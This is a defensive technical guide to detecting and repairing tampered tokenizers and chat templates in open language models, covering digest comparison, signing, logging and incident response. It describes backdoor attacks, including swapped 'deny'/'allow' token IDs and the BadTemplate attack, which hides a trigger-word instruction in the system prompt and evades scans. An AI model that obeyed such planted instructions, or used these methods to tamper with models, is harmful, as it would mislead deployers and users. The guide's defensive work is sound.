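An ordinary software update is a common cause of such differences. According to a comment in llama.cpp's conversion code, Hugging Face's Transformers library has written merge rules in a new format since version 4.45, so that the pieces can contain spaces. Loading a tokenizer and saving it again with a newer version can therefore change its digest. A comparison script should first convert both formats to the same list of pairs.

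New chat markers change the tokenizer but are usually harmless. For example, comparing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with DeepSeek-V3 should show 465 additions, no removals and no changed entries. For an ordinary fine-tune, any change to an existing word's ID is a much stronger warning sign than a new marker.

The added entries still need checking, because the tokenizer finds special strings before it splits the rest of the text. An added entry for an ordinary word would take precedence over the word's existing entry, even if the existing entry was unchanged. A simple test is to run a large sample of ordinary text through both tokenizers and compare the token IDs. Genuine chat markers shouldn't change any of them.

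Both tokenizers should also run in the same version of the software. Otherwise, a difference between them may come from the software rather than the files.

Before using its faster method, Zhang and Cao's program compares each part of the configuration that the server has loaded with a stored copy. If any part differs, the program leaves the text to the server's ordinary tokenizer, so a false alarm only makes processing slower. For a deployer who blocks a model after every mismatch, false alarms would be much more disruptive and would soon become a reason to switch the check off.

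### Other people's copies as references

Widespread copying can spread an altered tokenizer file, but it also gives defenders other copies to compare it with. If an intruder alters Qwen's file, a deployer can detect the change by comparing the file with NVIDIA's existing copies, even without having saved an earlier version.

Who controls the matching copies matters more than how many there are. In the August survey, 143 of the 146 byte-identical copies were in the original publisher's account, and the other three were NVIDIA's copies of Qwen's file. An intruder with full access to Qwen's account could change every copy in it. A few copies from unrelated accounts, uploaded at different times, are therefore better evidence than dozens from one account. Copies from unknown accounts are weaker evidence because an attacker can create several accounts and upload the same altered file to each.

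Related vocabularies can serve as partial references. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Ministral-3-8B have nearly identical vocabularies, so a deployer can check the IDs of ordinary words in one against the other. For gpt-oss, a deployer can use OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, which supports that tokenizer and doesn't depend on the file in the Hugging Face repository.

Comparing copies doesn't help if they all descend from an original that someone altered before it was copied. A separately published version may still reveal the change, and so may the model's behaviour if the developer trained the model before the alteration. If the developer trained the model with the altered mapping, the weights match the file and the mapping is that model's vocabulary.

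### The chat template and other companion files

A model can receive the wrong text even if its `tokenizer.json` matches the trusted copy. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* explains that, in addition to running the basic tokenizer, the Transformers library applies the chat template, inserts the start and end markers and can cut off text that is too long. Some of the settings for these steps are in separate files, so the comparison should also cover the tokenizer configuration, any separate list of added tokens and the chat template. If the repository has the older `vocab.json` and `merges.txt`, they should agree with `tokenizer.json`, because different programs may read different versions.

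*BadTemplate*, by Wang and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that changes only the template and leaves the vocabulary and weights the same. The altered template adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to give a chosen label whenever the input contains a trigger word or sentence. Chat models give the system prompt more weight than any other part of the input, and users of an ordinary chat program would not see the added instruction.

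The researchers tested the attack on six open models with five text-classification tasks. With a trigger word, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the attacker's label for 99.6% of film reviews and 100% of text messages, but for only 36% of product reviews, which had six possible labels. The two-label results are less impressive than they look because half of the test sentences really belonged to the attacker's label, so a model that ignored the trigger and classified everything correctly would score 50%.

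Accuracy on sentences without a trigger usually changed by only a few points. Exceptions included Mistral-Small, whose accuracy on text messages fell from 77% to 52%, about the level of guessing. An operator who tested that model would have noticed that something was wrong.

Three stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the attacker's label in at least 91% of cases on every task. Wang and colleagues put the instruction directly into the system prompt for these models instead of altering a template, so the result shows how often the models followed it. They suggest that the attack works better on models that follow instructions well, which would make it more dangerous as models improve.

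Hugging Face's scans didn't detect any of the altered templates. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. Their published rates imply that it called them malicious in only 15 of the 200 judgements. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better, but the task would still be difficult because an instruction to label certain messages in a certain way isn't obviously harmful when read on its own.

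A plain text comparison with the original template would have revealed the added instruction in all 40. But a fine-tune's template may differ for a good reason, such as supporting new tools, so someone has to read each difference. Running a sample conversation through both templates can miss a malicious change, because the change may take effect only when the conversation contains a phrase that the sample lacks.

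### Opening untrusted files safely

A malicious tokenizer file can exploit a fault in the software that loads it, even if nobody uses the model. OSV's *tokenizers BpeBuilder Buffer Overflow via merge token* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such a fault, CVE-2026-85670, in the code that Hugging Face's tokenizer library uses to build byte-pair tokenizers. The library reserves a block of memory as long as the longest vocabulary entry and writes the result of each merge rule into it. If a crafted rule produces a result too long for that block, the program crashes while loading the file, before it encodes any text.

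The main fault only causes a crash, but that could still stop a service that loads models automatically. A second fault in the same place might corrupt memory in some builds. According to OSV, the problem was observed in version 0.23.1 and affects every version up to 0.23.2. OSV lists no corrected release. The main fault probably doesn't affect all of those versions, because the source code of version 0.22.2 doesn't use a fixed block of memory at that point.

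Other loaders have had worse faults. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation for a tool that checks model files, describes CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models from Python. An attacker could take over the whole system by getting the program to load a malicious chat template. Unit 42 found that three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple would run code hidden in a model's configuration data. One of them, FlexTok, turns images into tokens. Two of the libraries work only with SafeTensors files, so storing the weights in a safe format did not protect users. The developers have fixed all three libraries, and Unit 42 had found no real attacks by December 2025.

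It therefore makes sense to start with the digest and the parsed comparison, which need only a hashing program and an ordinary JSON parser. The round trip and the test sentences require the real loader. A deployer can run them in a container with no network access, no passwords or keys, and a memory limit, so that a loader crash doesn't affect anything else.

### What scanners cover now

In May 2026, HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for altered tokenizers, as Holmes also reported. Several tools now examine the tokenizer file or the data around it, but their published descriptions don't show that any of them reliably finds a swap.

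Promptfoo's tool searches JSON files for web addresses, commands and passwords, and chat templates for dangerous code. It also makes basic checks on `vocab.txt`, the plain word list that older models use. These searches might find the web addresses and shell commands in Divyanshu's edits. But the vocabulary of any model that can write code contains many harmless pieces that look like parts of commands or addresses, so the tool must either raise many false alarms or ignore much of what it finds. Swapping "deny" and "allow" adds no suspicious text for the tool to find. The documentation doesn't mention comparing a vocabulary with a trusted copy.

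The free GGUF scanner c4nary focuses on chat markers. The software-security company Socket has an experimental scanner for models on Hugging Face. Its list of model formats includes GGUF but not `tokenizer.json`.

Hugging Face's own "Safe" label is no better as evidence, since the site's scans missed the altered templates in *BadTemplate*.

Layerfault's *tokenizer-security-suite* comes closest to what a defender needs. It is a set of clean and deliberately altered tokenizers for testing Layerfault's scanner. The planned rules cover hidden prompts, changed chat roles, conflicts between the start and end markers, and security-relevant differences between two tokenizers. None of the rule names mentions ordinary words. Layerfault still calls the rules candidates because it hasn't confirmed that the scanner detects these cases.

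A deployer can test a scanner by swapping two ordinary words in a private copy of a tokenizer and scanning the result. If the scanner misses the swap, the deployer still needs a script that compares every entry with a trusted copy.

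## Pinning, signing, monitoring and repairing

Comparing a tokenizer with a trusted copy shows only that the file was sound when it was checked. The publisher can later replace it, and an intruder can edit the deployer's own copy. The controls below keep a checked file from changing unnoticed, help people trace it, or limit the harm it can do, but each leaves some route of attack open.

| Control | Who applies it | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
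| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-lived upload keys | Base publisher, derivative author | Use of a key that leaked earlier | A hijacked build job, older keys that nobody revoked |
| Pinned revision | Derivative author, deployer | Later changes to the repository | A file already altered in that revision, edits to the local copy |
| Digest check at load | Deployer | Edits in a cache or container | A fault in the copy that supplied the digest |
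| Model signing | Base publisher and derivative author sign, deployer verifies | Changes between signing and verification | Changes before signing, look-alike models that an impostor signed |
| Bill of materials | Base publisher, derivative author | Nothing by itself, but it shows where a file came from | False or missing entries |
| Logs of token IDs | Deployer | Nothing, but they can expose a mismatch | Harm before anyone reads the logs |
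| Limits on agents | Deployer | Actions outside the agent's permissions | Harmful actions within them |

### Upload keys and pinned revisions

A base publisher should start by securing the upload key, because whoever holds it can replace the original file. Since June 2026, automated build systems have been able to upload models to Hugging Face without a stored access token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The build job instead proves its identity and receives a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*. If such a token leaked into public code, like the keys Lasso found in 2023, it would normally expire before a stranger noticed it.

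The publisher chooses which code repository may upload and can restrict uploads to one branch and one build script. Without those restrictions, any suitable job in that repository could publish a model. PyPI, which has a similar system, warns that a weakness in the build process can be as bad as a stolen credential.

Derivative authors and deployers can protect themselves from later changes by pinning a revision. The download command in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* accepts a commit hash, a branch name or a tag, but only the commit hash always refers to the same files. A branch moves with every update, and an owner can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit.

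Pinning a commit hash also helps if a stranger re-registers an abandoned account name. The download will fail unless the stranger's repository includes the original history, in which case the hash still leads to the original files.

Adapters need two pins, one for the adapter and one for the base model. A script that pins only the adapter may still fetch the latest tokenizer from the base repository.

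### Checking the file when it loads

Pinning determines which version of a file a deployer downloads, but the downloaded copy can still change. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the cache names each file after its hash. The name stays the same if someone later edits the file in place. NVIDIA's AI Red Team therefore recommends checking file integrity at runtime as well as at rest.

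Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares local files with the checksums on the company's site. A deployer should specify the pinned revision, because otherwise the command checks against the current main version, which an intruder may also have altered. By default, the command only warns about extra files. The Transformers library loads some optional tokenizer files if it finds them, so an intruder could add new tokens in a separate file without changing `tokenizer.json`. The `--fail-on-extra-files` option turns the warning into an error.

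The file could still change between the check and loading. A program can avoid this risk by reading `tokenizer.json` into memory once, comparing the digest of those bytes with the recorded one, and building the tokenizer from the same bytes. At 500 MB per second, hashing the 11.4 MB file from Qwen3-8B takes about 0.02 seconds, while hashing that model's entire 16.4 GB repository takes about 33 seconds. A deployer who finds a full check at every start too slow can still check the tokenizer every time.

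The expected digest has to be stored where an intruder can't change it. An intruder who can edit the program as well as the tokenizer can remove the check, so the check protects best when the program and the digest are on a read-only disk.

Containers need the same check at start-up. NVIDIA signs all the container images it publishes in its own catalogue, but an image's signature also covers any altered file included in the build. If the container downloads its model when it starts, the image signature doesn't cover the tokenizer. For Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, Holmes recommends the Sigstore Model Validation Operator, which stops a model from starting if its signature fails verification.

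### How model signing works

A digest shows whether a file has changed, but not who published it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains the model-signing project to add that information. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025, as announced by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. By default it uses Sigstore, a public signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the process, which works like this for a model with a tokenizer:

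1. The program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, including `tokenizer.json`. It writes each file's path and digest in a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary signing key.
3. The program signs the manifest, which covers all the files through their digests, and saves the result as a separate signature file. The model's own files don't change.
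4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log named Rekor.
5. Before loading the model, the deployer enters the identity that should have signed it. The program checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then recalculates the digests and compares them with the manifest.

Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct and verified it. After someone deleted the configuration file, verification failed with a signature mismatch. Changing one character of the tokenizer should also make verification fail, because the tokenizer's digest would no longer match.

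Signing a manifest of the model's files is safer than signing each file separately, because the manifest specifies which files belong together. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one model with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

The software can also verify only part of a model, which saves time if a repository has weights in several formats. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, presents this as an advantage. However, if a deployer leaves the tokenizer and its companion files out of a partial check, the check will not detect tampering with them.

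The temporary key removes the risk that a permanent signing key leaks, but someone who takes over the publisher's account could still sign an altered model. The public log helps detect this. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that a company can monitor it for signatures made by a rogue insider. But someone has to do the monitoring, and the log doesn't stop anyone from loading the model before the signature is noticed.

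Verification also depends on the deployer entering the right identity. Whoever publishes a look-alike repository can sign it with a valid certificate, and the check will pass if the deployer copies the expected identity from that repository's description. The identity should come from the real publisher's website or an earlier trusted release.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, but the badge doesn't verify the copy on a customer's machine. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's packaged model servers check file checksums automatically but don't verify signatures. To do that, customers must find the exact model version, download its files, signature and certificate, and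 run the OpenSSF tool.

Google has tested a simpler approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a system that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it. The case study calls the system both an integration and a prototype, so it is weak evidence that most Kaggle models now have signatures.

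Hugging Face offers a different kind of signing, in which publishers sign their commits with GPG, a general-purpose signing program, and the website marks each signed commit as "Verified" or "Unverified". Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes this as proof of who made a commit. This verification doesn't check the tokenizer in a deployer's cache. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's labels.

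A Hugging Face publisher can still use the OpenSSF tool and upload the signature as an ordinary file next to the model. There seems to be no published count of how many do. Holmes also lists the package sites PyPI, Maven Central and Homebrew as users of the signing infrastructure. Their use shows that the infrastructure works at scale for software, but not that model publishers have adopted it.

### An honest signature on an altered tokenizer

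A signature shows that files have not changed since signing, but it does not reveal earlier tampering, which a derivative model can inherit from its base model. Suppose an intruder swaps "deny" and "allow" in a base model's tokenizer. An honest developer then downloads the model, fine-tunes it and signs the result. The manifest contains the digest of the altered tokenizer, so verification succeeds for every user.

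NVIDIA's catalogue offers a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta created. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users can tell whether the tokenizer matches the original only by comparing it with Meta's copy.

Google (2025) recommends verifying a model before using it in further training, as well as at upload and deployment. If the base publisher signed a clean tokenizer, the first of these checks would have caught the intruder's edit before the developer copied it. CoSAI also recommends linking the signatures, so that a deployer can trace a derivative model back to its base and compare the tokenizer's digest at each stage.

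Linked signatures don't help if the base publisher signed a file that someone had already altered. Google says its scheme also depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. A tokenizer exists before training begins, so a base publisher can sign it then and later compare the release copy with the signed version.

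### Recording the tokenizer separately

A derivative's author should record the tokenizer's digest and origin separately from the weights. The usual place is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. For the tokenizer in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which is identical to Qwen3-8B's, a useful entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | `tokenizer.json` |
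| SHA-256 digest | The full digest, which begins `aeb13307a71a` |
| Origin | Qwen3-8B, with the full commit hash |
| Digest of the parsed contents | A second digest that ignores JSON layout |
| Changes after copying | None |
| Tokenizer used in training | The digest of the file that converted the training text |

A separate digest for the tokenizer is much more useful than a single digest for the whole model. If 50 people quantize a model in different ways and copy its tokenizer, the resulting models have 50 different digests but share one tokenizer digest, which is what someone searching for an altered tokenizer needs. For a GGUF model, the author can use the metadata to record the digests of the original file and the tokenizer data.

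Official guidance doesn't require any of this. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials in May. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), they include component identifiers, cryptographic hashes, dependencies and a model's lineage. These fields suit a tokenizer well, but SecurityWeek quotes the agencies as saying the elements "are not mandatory" and create no legal requirements. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 document to change as AI develops.

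The G7 elements supplement a general list for all software. The 2026 version of that list adds a hash value and a hash algorithm for each component (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), so a tokenizer listed as its own component should have a hash value. But none of the new fields is specific to tokenizers, so a publisher could probably list the entire model as one component.

CycloneDX, the subject of OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026), can list a single file as a component with its own digest and ancestors, but getting people to fill in this information is harder. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that bills of materials generated for Hugging Face models had all the required structure but limited information specific to AI. A deployer therefore needs to check that the tokenizer's origin is included, because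 a bill of materials can be valid without it.

### Logging token IDs

NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns that text-only logs may not be enough to explain strange behaviour caused by an altered tokenizer. A deployer should also record the model's input and output token IDs, and the tokenizer's digest each time the service starts.

In an encoding attack on bert-base-uncased, the text log might contain "deny all unauthorized users" while the ID log contains 3499 for the first word. A trusted tokenizer decodes 3499 as "allow", which exposes the mismatch. In Divyanshu's deletion example, the trusted tokenizer would decode ID 3973 as `ls`, but the shell's log would show a command to delete a file.

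To check a model's output, the deployer should decode the recorded token IDs with a trusted copy of the tokenizer instead of re-encoding the recorded text. A model can write the same word using different tokens, so re-encoding the text may give different IDs even when nothing is wrong. The trusted copy should run on a separate machine, where an intruder who edited the service's tokenizer can't change it.

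Storing token IDs takes little extra space. An agent that processes 11,000 tokens per task and completes 1,000 tasks a day produces 11 million IDs. At four bytes each, that is 44 MB before compression. Token IDs need the same privacy protection as the text, because anyone with the tokenizer can turn them back into what users wrote.

A small program can also decode a sample of the IDs every few minutes, compare the result with the logged text, and raise an alarm if they differ, ignoring harmless differences such as spacing. But an altered command may already have run by then, so an agent also needs limits that apply before it acts.

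### Tool calls with less room for damage

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* also recommends structured tool interfaces, human approval and logs of every action. Structured interfaces help most directly with altered commands. Suppose an agent has a tool that takes a folder name and can only list files. If a tokenizer changes the folder name to a deletion command, the tool looks for a folder with that name and returns an error, whereas a general shell tool would run the command.

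The program that checks each call can also ask a person to confirm certain calls, such as any access-control change from "deny" to "allow". The confirmation message has to come from the program, because an altered tokenizer could also change a message written by the model. Network limits still matter, because a permitted tool may be able to send data to an outside server.

### Responding when 80 repositories share the file

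In Zhang and Cao's survey, 80 repositories have the Qwen3-8B tokenizer file, including the original. Suppose a hypothetical base model's tokenizer file is also in 80 repositories, and an intruder swapped "deny" and "allow" in it after training but before release. All 80 repositories then contain the altered file. Each step of the response needs its own check.

1. Stop loading the altered file. Deployers add its digest to a list of refused files and restart every service, because a running program may keep the old tokenizer in memory after someone replaces the file. They save the altered file and the logs for the investigation. Meanwhile, the base publisher revokes any keys that may have leaked and finds out how the intruder got in. To check this step, deployers try to load the altered file on an isolated test machine, which should refuse it, and confirm that no running service reports the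 bad digest.

2. Restore a trusted copy. In this case, the publisher can take it from the protected records of the training run. The parsed comparison should find no differences between the restored file and the training copy, and "deny" should have its original ID again. The publisher then uploads and signs a new revision. The altered revision remains available to anyone who pinned it, and any signature on it stays valid, so the publisher has to announce its commit hash and digest. Deployers should also delete it from their caches, which keep old revisions.

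3. Identify the derivatives. Base-model tags and the model-tree filters described in Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) help produce a list of candidates. The publisher needs only `tokenizer.json` from each. For 80 files the size of Qwen3-8B's, that is 912 MB, compared with 1.3 TB for complete repositories of that size. Searching by digest finds the 80 exact copies but misses files with a different layout. Zhang and Cao found 48 such files alongside 157 exact copies, including the originals, which would suggest about 24 more here. To check the search, the publisher looks up the IDs of "deny" and "allow" in the candidates that didn't match, including GGUF versions.

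4. Decide which models need retraining. Most need only the clean file, but a model that learned the swap may behave worse with it. The table uses invented results for the 80 exact copies.

| Type of model | Repositories | Finding | Need only the clean file | Need retraining or rebuilding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1 | Training finished before the swap | 1 | 0 |
| Quantized or converted copies | 50 | Nobody trained them | 50 | 0 |
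| Merges | 5 | One has a parent that learned the swap | 4 | 1 |
| Adapters | 14 | Three fail tests with the clean file | 11 | 3 |
| Full fine-tunes | 10 | Four learned the swap | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | | 72 | 8 |

Stored training IDs or the embedding rows can help identify the tokenizer an author used. The check tests every adapter, merge and full fine-tune on requests containing both words, using the tokenizer the author intends to publish.

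5. Notify the authors. The message should give both digests, the bad commit, the two affected words and the date of the change. For the 50 quantized copies and the four unaffected merges, the publisher can send a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept directly. The other 25 derivatives need a discussion first, because some of them need more than a new file. Hugging Face's command-line tool supports both kinds of message. A closed discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the model, so the publisher should check the repository's files again.

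For the 72 models that need only the clean file, the publisher can confirm the repair by comparing the file's digest with the trusted one. For the other eight, the publisher also needs the author's test results, since a correct tokenizer doesn't show that the weights match it. If an author doesn't respond, the publisher can ask Hugging Face to disable the repository. The publisher should repeat the search after a few weeks, because someone may have made a new derivative from an altered copy before its author replaced the file.
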